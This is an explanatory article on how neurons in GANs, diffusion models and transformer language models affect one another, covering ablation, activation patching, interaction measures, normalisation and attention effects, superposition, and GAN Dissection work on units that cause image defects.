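# How neurons affect one another in deep generative models, and how those effects are measured

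## Neurons, generative models and what counts as an interaction

Deep generative models are neural networks that produce new text, images or other data resembling the examples in their training set. Chatbots use one kind and image generators use others. All of them compute their output through layers of neurons, small units that each compute a number, and changing one neuron's value can alter the values of many later ones. Researchers can read all these values because the network is a computer program, but they mostly don't know which neurons affect which others, by how much, or how changing two at once affects the output.

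The lack is partly due to the number of possible neuron combinations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model that Meta released with open weights, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all. They form roughly 105 billion pairs, not counting groups of three or more.

### What a neuron is

A neuron takes numbers from earlier in the network, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 give a sum of 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.666.

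Many image generators consist mainly of convolutional layers, where the counterpart of a neuron is a unit. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the whole image grid and produces a value at every position. The resulting grid of values is called a feature map, and each feature map is one unit. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position within it.

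Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of block. Attention blocks carry information from one position in the text to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each position separately. A neuron in a transformer is one hidden coordinate of an MLP block, taken after the nonlinearity. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word more broadly, for any single dimension of any component's output. By that definition, one layer of the language model BERT has 768 neurons and one attention head has 64.

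There is a good reason for the narrower use. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden coordinate separately, so it makes some sense to treat each one as a unit, which is not true of the coordinates of the block's final output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about a hundred times fewer hidden coordinates than output coordinates to account for how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Still, a neuron need not represent a single concept, and it often will not if networks spread each concept over several neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds.

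### How the models produce output

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that are trained together. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator scores how likely an image is to be real. The discriminator is trained to separate real images from generated ones, while the generator is trained to raise the scores of its own images. After training, engineers usually keep only the generator. A typical convolutional generator starts from a very small grid, say 4 × 4 positions with hundreds of units at each, and alternates convolution with enlargement until it reaches full resolution. It produces an image in a single pass, so a change to an early unit travels through the later layers once.

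A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, often a few dozen. During training, engineers add known amounts of noise to real images and train the network to predict the noise. To make a new image, the program subtracts part of the predicted noise, feeds the result back into the network and repeats, usually with a text prompt as a further input. Some of these networks are convolutional and others are transformers. The network uses the same neurons at every step, so changing one for the whole run affects every step, and each step after the first receives an input that the earlier changes have already altered.

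A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, passes these lists through its layers, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The program uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Most experiments on neurons cover the prediction of just one token.

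### The running sum in a transformer

The layers of a transformer communicate through a running sum, the residual stream. There is one such stream for each token position. Every block takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, and Arora and colleagues write a whole layer as

residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

with the token's initial list of numbers as the starting value. The MLP output is itself a sum. For a block with n neurons whose activations are h₁ to hₙ,

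MLP output = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

where wₖ is the write vector of neuron k, a direction that stays the same whatever the text. (Some models add a constant vector.) On the input side each neuron has read weights, which it multiplies with a rescaled copy of the stream. In Llama models a neuron has two sets of read weights, and its activation is the product of the two results, one of them after a nonlinearity.

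So changing neuron k's activation from h to h′ changes the stream by exactly (h′ − h)wₖ at that point. Two neurons in the same layer therefore cannot change each other's contribution to the stream. One can change the other's effect only in later layers, through their nonlinear functions, attention and rescaling.

### Ablation and patching

To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers use ablation, which means overwriting the neuron's activation and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, mean ablation with the neuron's average over a dataset, and resample ablation with its value on another input. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the current prompt, 0.5 on average over the dataset and 0.2 on another prompt, zero ablation moves the stream by −3w, mean ablation by −2.5w and resample ablation by −2.8w.

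In that case the choice hardly matters, but it matters a great deal for a neuron that sits near 3 on every input. Mean ablation then changes almost nothing, while zero ablation removes a constant that later layers may rely on. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) credits Chan and colleagues with the objection that both methods take the model too far from activations that could actually occur.

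Patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input, and the choice of that input determines which activations an experimenter can identify. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation in place of the original. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation depends on the landmark and affects the output. Activations that reflect only the sentence's language are the same in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. To find those, the experimenter would patch in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence.

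Patching can also be done in two directions. Researchers can put values from the altered prompt into the normal run to see what breaks the behaviour, or put values from the normal run into the altered one to see what restores it. The two directions can give quite different results.

### Direct and total effect

The target of an experiment can be the model's output or another neuron. A neuron's direct effect on a target is the part of its influence that passes through no other neuron, though in a transformer it may still pass through attention. The total effect is its influence over all paths. Suppose raising neuron a by 1 raises neuron c by 2 directly and also raises neuron b by 1, and each unit increase in b lowers c by 1.5. The direct effect of a on c is then 2, and the total effect is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

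If b had lowered c by 2, the total effect would have been zero, even though every link in the chain is real. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have lived anyway. Mueller thinks chains like this are the normal case in neural networks, where many paths run in parallel.

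My numbers above would be too kind if taken as typical, since the paths in that example simply add.

In a transformer, the effects of a change along separate paths need not add up to its total effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the total effect of a change in the input is the sum of the effect only through a given component, the effect only around it, and an interaction between the two. The interaction term is zero when everything downstream is linear (up to a constant), and it tends to grow with the size of the change.

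### Measuring the outcome

The most common measure of these effects in language models is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here Rome minus Paris. It suits transformers because logits are nearly a linear function of the residual stream, so each component's contribution roughly adds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) rescale it so that 1 means a patch has fully restored the normal behaviour and 0 means it has restored nothing. A weakness of the logit difference is that it also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

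KL divergence compares the model's entire output distribution before and after an intervention. If P(t) is the probability of token t in the original model and Q(t) is its probability after the intervention, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive when they differ, whether the change improves the output, harms it or is unrelated to the behaviour under study.

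For images the usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Researchers pass a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through an image classifier, take the activations of a late layer and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each set. Then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. FID describes a collection of images, so it can improve while a particular picture gets worse.

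### Necessary and sufficient

A neuron or group of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if removing it disrupts the behaviour. It is sufficient if keeping it and removing its competitors preserves the behaviour, though this always depends on what else the experimenter leaves running.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, set numerical thresholds for necessity and sufficiency. They call a group necessary on a prompt if zero-ablating it produces a KL divergence of at least 0.7. To test sufficiency, they keep the group, ablate the other MLP neurons in the same layers (except a few that are active on almost all inputs) and require a divergence of at most 0.2. They also check that ablating those layers without keeping the group substantially changes the output, since otherwise the sufficiency test would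 be trivial to pass.

Six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B form a group that promotes words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing them gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-active neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. The group is thus necessary and sufficient within its layers.

No single neuron in the group of six was necessary. On 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers already ablated, Shilov and colleagues removed the six one at a time. The mean divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, compared with 0.06 with all six in place. Removing two particular members together raised it to 0.65.

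### Interaction

The quantity that captures this is the interaction of two neurons. Write loss(a removed) for the amount by which the outcome falls when an experimenter removes neuron a. Then

interaction of a and b = loss(a and b removed) − loss(a removed) − loss(b removed)

Three toy networks show what it detects. Each has two neurons with activations a = b = 1, and removing a neuron sets its activation to zero.

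| Output | Intact | Without a | Without b | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |
| a × b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |

With a sum, the effects of removing each neuron alone add up exactly to the effect of removing both. With the maximum, either neuron alone can produce the full output, so the output drops only when both are removed. With the product, each neuron contributes only when the other is present, so once one is removed, removing the second has no further effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same patterns as ADDER, OR and AND gates.

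In the second case, removing one neuron at a time gives both neurons a score of zero, which wrongly suggests that neither matters. Starting with both neurons off reveals their effect, because switching either one back on restores the full output of 1. But that test fails on the product, where restoring one neuron alone has no effect on the output. Chen and colleagues therefore combine removal and restoration. A complete search of a larger group has to try every combination of neurons, which is manageable for six neurons (64 subsets) but much harder for forty (about a trillion). Sajjad and colleagues class this problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

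Trained models contain all three patterns, at least among attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block. The standard test case is GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing eleven heads with overlapping roles together lowered the model's margin for the right name by 1.30, while the effects of removing each head separately added up to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was close to the sum of the separate effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured 36 pairs in which one head relies on information from another and found a negative interaction in every pair.

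There is less evidence for individual neurons. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) applied the formula above to 184 neuron pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The interactions were noisy and provided no coherent correction to the sum of the single effects. However, the pairs came from the neurons with the highest individual importance, so a pair like the one in the maximum network would probably have been excluded.

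Authors differ on the sign of this number. In *Hedonic Neurons* (2025), a positive value means cooperation and a negative one means redundancy. The interpretation also assumes that both neurons help. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing two units together from a small image classifier improved accuracy on one class by 5.16 percentage points, while removing them separately improved it by 3.14 and 0.45. The formula gives −1.57, but this doesn't show that the two units depend on each other to do useful work.

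The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, with one rival answer and otherwise equal logits. Removing both lowers the logit by 4 and removing either one lowers it by 2, so their interaction in logits is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. For the same neurons, removing one lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.98 to 0.88 and removing both lowers it to 0.50, so their interaction in probability is about 0.48 − 0.10 − 0.10 = +0.28.

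### The engineer's problem

An engineer who has traced a smear in generated images to one unit, or a wrong answer to one neuron, still does not know what changing it will do to the others. Setting it to zero changes the input of everything downstream. If a second neuron produces the same fault, as in the maximum network, the repair appears to do nothing. A neuron that was useful only in combination with the removed one may stop contributing, as in the product. Turning a unit up is no more predictable. Feucht and Bau describe a GAN in which activating the "door" units adds doors to an image where a door would make sense, but not in the sky. The effect of the units depends on what the rest of the network is computing at that spot.

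## How one neuron affects another, and why the effects are hard to follow

A neuron in a transformer can affect another neuron in five ways. Its output can reach the second neuron directly through the residual stream or indirectly through other neurons. It can also change what an attention head does, the normalisation before every block, or the model's output, which then comes back as input. Each path makes influence hard to trace for a different reason.

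### Directly through the residual stream

Take a neuron a and a neuron b in a later layer. Neuron a adds its write vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and b multiplies the stream by its read weights. So, leaving normalisation aside for now,

contribution of a to b's input = h × (w · r)

where h is a's activation, w is a's write vector and r is b's read weights. The dot product w · r multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In a toy stream of three numbers, with w = (0.5, −1, 0) and r = (2, 0.5, 1), it is 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. If a's activation is 3, a adds 1.5 to b's input.

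What this does to b depends on the rest of the stream. If b uses ReLU:

| The rest of the stream adds | b with a | b without a | Effect of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Although the connection is 0.5 in every row, the effect is different in each because ReLU sets negative values to zero. Anyone with the weights can compute the connection without running the model.

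Connections are also almost never exactly zero. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space have a cosine of around 1/√4,096, or 1/64, in magnitude. One such overlap is negligible, but a layer has 14,336 neurons. If all of them were equally active and their overlaps had random signs, their combined contribution would be about √14,336/64 ≈ 1.9 times that of a single perfectly aligned neuron. This is an overestimate, probably a large one, because trained weights are not random and many neurons are near zero at any given time, but it is still a reason to check small connections before discarding them.

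Llama, Gemma and other recent models complicate the formula, because their neurons are gated, meaning that they multiply two readings of the stream:

activation = Swish(gate reading) × linear reading

Swish(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)). It is close to z when z is large, slightly negative when z is moderately negative, and close to zero when z is very negative. Suppose a affects only b's linear reading, to which it adds 1.5 as before. Then b's activation rises by 5.9 if its gate reading is 4, but falls by 0.4 if its gate reading is −1. The sign of a's effect on b therefore depends on the gate reading, which a does not affect. So any neuron that affects b's gate reading interacts with a, in the same way as the two neurons whose activations multiply.

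The sign can change again at b's output. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a strongly positive gate reading and a strongly negative linear reading give a strongly negative activation. A gated neuron therefore adds its write vector on some prompts and subtracts it on others, so an engineer can know that b is involved without knowing the direction of its effect.

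Gerstner and Schütze found some regularity when they compared neurons' read weights with their write vectors in 12 models. Neurons in the early and middle layers tend to write in the direction they read, which strengthens it, while later ones tend to write against it. So a change made in an early layer may well grow before it shrinks. But the weights do not show how active each neuron is on real text.

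### Through neurons in between

If neuron a changes neuron b, and b changes neuron c, then a has also changed c. Each link has its own threshold or gate, so a can affect c on one prompt but not on another.

Llama-3.1-8B has 30 layers between its first and last. For any neuron in the first layer and any neuron in the last, 430,080 chains connect the two through exactly one other neuron, and about 89 billion connect them through exactly two. Most of these chains presumably have almost no effect, but counting them does not show which ones matter.

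Some neurons counteract each other. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied retrained copies of GPT-2 and found neurons that raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others that lower the probability of such a set. Promoting neurons become more common after the middle of the network, but suppressing neurons outnumber them near the very end. The suppressing neurons were most often active when the next token did belong to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that many neurons with partly independent errors combine into one better-calibrated estimate. An engineer who turns down a single year-promoting neuron therefore changes only one of many contributions to that estimate, and may also lower the activations of suppressing neurons that depend on the same signal.

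They were also surprised by the number of near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the start of a text. Very few of these neurons had duplicate weights. The copies may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones, or they may average out each other's errors. Either way, removing one can leave the effect on c almost unchanged, even before later components compensate for the removal (self-repair).

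### Through attention

An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes a score for each position, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and combines the copied information in those proportions. A neuron can change either the information the head copies or the shares.

The first kind of change is fairly easy to trace. As long as the shares stay fixed, the head multiplies a's write vector w by a fixed matrix M and by the share s of a's position. Neuron a then contributes s × h × (Mw · r) to b, which may be many tokens later.

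A change in a head's attention shares is harder to follow because it alters what the head copies from every position at once. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that switch heads off by changing these shares. Heads often place much of their attention on the first token, whose contribution is the same on every prompt and, for most heads, very small. In one GPT-2 medium model, the median head's output for that token was 19.4 times smaller than its average for other tokens. More attention to the first token leaves less for the rest of the text. Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to the first token and 30% and 20% to two others, and a neuron raises the first token's score by 2. The shares become about 88%, 7% and 5%. The other two tokens keep their ratio, but the head now copies only about a quarter as much from them.

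To test this, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the contribution of neuron 3594 in layer 4 only from the input of one head in layer 5. Where the neuron had been active, the head's attention to the first token fell and its output grew.

Even without a direct connection to b, a neuron like this can block whatever the head would have brought to b, including the effects of neurons at other positions. Methods that hold the shares fixed don't capture this. Arora and colleagues hold them fixed to keep the calculation linear when they compute influence between neurons in Llama, so their connection strengths leave out this kind of blocking.

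### Through normalisation

Before a block reads the stream, a normalisation step divides it by a measure of its overall size. Llama divides by the root mean square of the entries, while GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which divides by their standard deviation.

Root-mean-square normalization lets one neuron affect another even when their weights don't overlap. Suppose the stream holds four numbers, (4, 0, 0, 0), and neuron b reads only the first. The root mean square is √(16/4) = 2, so b reads 4/2 = 2. If neuron a then writes 3 into the second entry, the root mean square rises to √(25/4) = 2.5 and b reads 4/2.5 = 1.6. Neuron a has reduced b's input by a fifth, although the dot product between a's write vector and b's read weights is zero. The same rescaling applies to every other reading of the stream at that position.

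Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that each component affects almost every later one in this way. Researchers usually avoid the problem by treating the size as a constant. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Estimates of the heads' direct effects on the right token's logit were off by 49% of the average effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%).

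They also showed that language models can do without the step. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The resulting GPT-2 models predicted text almost as well as the originals, and the error in the direct effects fell to zero. But attribution patching, a method that estimates the result of a patch from gradients, did not become significantly more accurate, presumably because the network's other nonlinearities still cause errors in its estimates.

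Some neurons appear to work mainly through normalisation. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model with a very large write vector and almost no effect on any particular logit. They called such neurons entropy neurons, after the measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. When they raised the neuron's activation, the normalisation divided by a larger number and all the logits moved closer together. With two candidate tokens at logits 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 0.88. Halving both logits lowers that probability to 0.73, so the same token is still the more likely one, but by a smaller margin.

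*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens. A matrix converts the final stream into logits, and in GPT-2 small about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on the result. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions, so they enlarge the stream but have little direct effect on the logits. To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once normally and once with the normalisation held constant. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons, some of which kept only a small fraction of their effect when the normalisation was held constant. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, up to the 7-billion-parameter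 version of Llama 2. In a further check, Baroni and colleagues found that GPT-2's entropy neurons are inactive in the models without LayerNorm.

Entropy neurons also interact with one another. Gurnee and colleagues found a second neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.89) and makes the model more confident. They also found that raising the first neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, which they did not explain. This may be because adding a vector to a stream that already points the other way makes the stream smaller. If so, the sign of one neuron's effect would depend on how active the opposing neuron is.

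Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small repeated 100-token excerpts, which make a model very confident the second time through. When they capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first time through, the model's entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. They then disabled the attention heads that detect repetition by forcing them to attend only to the first token. Disabling one head alone lowered the neuron's activation considerably. Disabling either of two others alone made little difference, but disabling them together with the first lowered the activation further, so testing one head at a time would have missed their effect.

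### Through the output

Within a single pass, a neuron in a transformer can affect only neurons in later layers. It can affect earlier layers on the next pass, through the model's output. For example, a neuron in the last layer can change which token is chosen next, and that token becomes part of the input to the next pass, where it changes the values of neurons in the first layer. Two neurons in the same layer can affect each other only through the chosen token.

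Effects along this path can be abrupt. Suppose there are two candidate tokens and the program always picks the likelier one. Lowering the favourite's probability from 0.90 to 0.60 doesn't change the text, but lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 replaces the token, and every neuron processes a different text from then on. If the program instead picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, either change shifts the odds, and an experimenter needs many runs to see the effect. An experiment that stops after one token doesn't measure any effects along this path.

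Diffusion models have no such rounding. Each denoising step passes the whole image to the next, so even a small change carries over into the altered neuron's own later inputs. Measuring the effect at a single step is therefore not enough to tell whether it will grow or fade.

### The simpler wiring of a GAN

A plain convolutional GAN avoids most of these problems. It has no residual stream, no attention heads and no loop. Many generators use batch normalisation, which after training divides by a fixed number, so it does not link one unit to another as LayerNorm does. (Some GANs add attention or normalise each image separately, and then the corresponding difficulties return.)

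A unit connects directly only to the units in the next layer. With 3 × 3 filters, each connection consists of nine weights, and two adjacent 512-unit layers have 262,144 connections between them. By contrast, a neuron in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B connects directly to all 444,416 neurons in later layers.

A unit affects units beyond the next layer only indirectly. A unit in layer 3 reaches a unit in layer 7 through layers 4, 5 and 6. With 512 units in each of those layers, about 134 million paths connect the two units. Filters also spread a change to neighbouring positions, and each enlargement of the grid widens the affected patch, so a change at one inner position of the first 4 × 4 grid can eventually affect most of the picture.

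### The number of pairs

Testing every pair of neurons would make the pathways less of a problem, but there are too many pairs to test. At a thousand pairs a second, testing the 105 billion pairs in Llama-3.1-8B would take more than three years for a single prompt. Testing the roughly 16 quadrillion groups of three at the same rate would take half a million years.

Even this is based on one measurement per neuron. Because a neuron can do different things at different positions in the text, Arora and colleagues count it separately at each position. A twenty-token prompt then has 9.2 million combinations of neuron and position, and 42 trillion pairs of those combinations.

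Most pairs are surely uninteresting, but it is hard to know which ones to skip, because testing neurons one at a time misses pairs like the one in the maximum network.

### Neurons with several meanings

Even a complete table of the effects between pairs of neurons would be hard to interpret, because many neurons don't represent just one thing. The 2022 paper *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds to many unrelated features of the input.

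The usual explanation is superposition. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) puts the hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, almost at right angles to the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) assumes that the concepts far outnumber the dimensions. A small case shows how the scheme works and what it costs. Put three concepts into a layer with only two numbers:

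- concept A: (1, 0)
- concept B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- concept C: (−0.5, −0.87)

A concept is read by taking the dot product with its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only A is present, the results are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, which become zero, so the reading is correct. If A and B are both present, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each instead of 1. The scheme works well if the concepts rarely occur together, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* predicts that superposition is useful mainly for sparse concepts.

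Suppose an engineer tries to remove A by setting the first number to zero. A disappears, but B or C, when present, now reads about 0.75 instead of 1. The first number helps represent all three concepts, so no setting of it affects A alone.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates the effect in very small networks and expects the basic phenomenon to generalise, but calls its findings on geometry and learning much more uncertain. Polysemantic neurons may also have another cause. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that chance overlaps in a network's random starting weights can produce such neurons even when there are more neurons than concepts. If that happens often in practice, adding neurons would not be enough to separate the concepts.

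To find the separate meanings in a neuron's weights, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split the weights of randomly chosen neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it into components, each tied to its own small set of tokens. Removing one component from the read weights weakened the neuron's response to matching inputs and preserved its response to others. This is decent evidence that one neuron can do several separable jobs, but it doesn't show how many, because the procedure searches for a new component in each of 50 rounds.

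When a neuron responds to several unrelated things, its average influence on another neuron can be misleading. For example, a neuron might respond both to legal terms and to bird names, and feed a gated neuron in a later layer. In contracts the gate is open and the influence is strongly positive, while in texts about birds the gate's value is slightly negative, and so is the influence. An average over both kinds of text describes neither, and may be near zero depending on the mix. Arora and colleagues therefore allow both the relevant neurons and the connections between them to differ from one input to the next.

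Neurons can still be a useful unit of study. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce Llama-3.1-8B's choice of verb form almost perfectly. They also found that circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of learned features, which researchers introduced largely to avoid superposition. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow and regular task, so these results may be close to the best case.

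### What has changed since 2021

In their 2021 survey, Sajjad and colleagues wrote that existing methods "at large, ignore interaction between neurons". Methods that searched a corpus for text that activates a neuron examined each neuron separately. Some classifiers trained on activations could spread their weight over groups of neurons, but no one had checked whether they handled such groups properly. The field also had no standard benchmark, so even studies of the same model were not comparable.

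The complaint no longer holds in that form. Gurnee, Stolfo and their colleagues have traced the effects of individual neurons through attention and normalisation, and Arora and colleagues compute the strengths of connections between single neurons. Shilov and colleagues test groups of neurons together. Methods that locate circuits now have a shared benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and Arora and colleagues tested theirs on it. But each effort covers only a few neurons, tasks or paths, and all of them concern language models.

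*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. The study varied those neurons by measured amounts and recorded how the contributions of 81 later components changed. Some of these components were neurons, and the rest were other fixed directions in the weights. A component's contribution tended to change more when its read weights were better aligned with the write vectors of the varied neurons, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 depending on the model.

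So the dot product partly predicts real influence. But the score covers only the direct path and ignores sign, so an engineer can't use it to predict whether a later component will reinforce a change or oppose it. The score also correlated about as strongly with each component's contribution in the unmodified model as with the coupling, so some of its correlation with the coupling may come from components that contribute a lot anyway.

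## Locating the units behind visible defects in GAN images

Engineers first met this problem in GANs, where faults are easy to see. For example, a generated church might have a hole in its wall, or a face might have a stain on the forehead, and an engineer would want to know which units produced the defect. Between 2018 and 2022, two research groups, one centred at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one at KAIST in South Korea, developed ways to find such units. Some repairs based on these methods worked well, while others left the defect in place or damaged parts of the image that had been fine.

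GANs are no longer the main type of image generator. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), diffusion training was more stable and easier to scale, and diffusion models soon overtook GANs in quality and diversity. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, describe a later move from diffusion to flow matching, in which the network learns the direction that carries noise towards an image. Other current generators are autoregressive, producing an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text (*Image Generation Models*, 2026). Results from GANs may not carry over to any of these models. But a GAN produces an image in one pass and usually has no attention, so a repair that fails in a GAN is unlikely to be easier in the other models.

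### Matching units to objects

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied Progressive GANs, which are convolutional generators trained first on small images and then on larger ones. The models generated scenes such as churches, bedrooms and kitchens. Much of the work focused on layer 4, which has 512 units at 8 × 8 resolution.

To find out what a unit draws, the researchers enlarge its feature map to the size of the image and mark every pixel where the activation exceeds a threshold. A segmentation model, a separate network that assigns each pixel to an object class, marks the pixels that show a tree, for example. The match between the two is the intersection over union:

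IoU = pixels marked by both / pixels marked by either

with both counts averaged over many images. If a unit marks 30 pixels, trees cover 50 and the two areas share 20, the IoU is 20/60, or 0.33. The researchers choose the threshold at which the marked area is most informative about the object.

One unit in a dining-room model matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room model, 65 of 512 units matched sofas.

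A close match between a unit's activation and an object does not prove that the unit generates the object, and the model may generate the object without that unit. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a window unit in a model that generates images of kitchens. The unit's peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the image would contain a large window. But the model often generated large windows while the unit was inactive, so other units can presumably generate them too.

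### Switching units off and on

To test for cause, Bau and colleagues force a set of units off or on and count the pixels of the object in the new image. Off means zero. On means a fixed value, the unit's average activation at places where the object appears. The average causal effect is then

effect of a set on a class = area of the class with the set on − area with the set off

averaged over images and positions, and divided by the class's usual area so that rare and common objects are comparable.

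Most objects depend on several units, so the researchers looked for sets of 20. A layer of 512 units contains about 4 × 10³⁵ such sets. Instead of trying them, they gave every unit a dial α between 0 and 1, which sets how far the intervention goes:

- switched off: (1 − α) × activation
- switched on: α × fixed value + (1 − α) × activation

Gradient descent adjusts the settings of all 512 units together to make the causal effect large, with a penalty that keeps the settings small. The researchers then keep the 20 units with the highest settings. Because it adjusts the units together, this search can in principle find units that matter only in combination. But it gives only one number per unit, so it doesn't show which of the 20 depend on which others.

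Switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the model has learned that the scene always contains it. Another possible explanation is that more than 20 units produce chairs.

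In the 2020 paper, removing the 20 units of a church model that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% over 10,000 images. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The model had evidently computed parts of the building that the trees then covered, so the visible effect of the wall units depended on whether the tree units were active.

Feucht and Bau's example of the door units comes from this line of work. The researchers set the same 20 units to the same values at different positions. This produced doors on buildings, most readily where there was already a window, and their size, material and orientation suited the wall. It produced almost nothing on trees or in the sky. Since the 20 values and the weights stayed the same, the difference must come from the activations of the other units. This is solid evidence that units interact, but it does not identify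 which other units are responsible.

### Removing the units that draw defects

Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated each unit most strongly and flagged the units whose images had visible defects. They found 20 such units among 512 in about ten minutes. Setting these units to zero lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas setting 20 random units to zero left it almost unchanged at 43.17. Human raters judged the repaired image more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons, compared with 49.9% when random units were removed.

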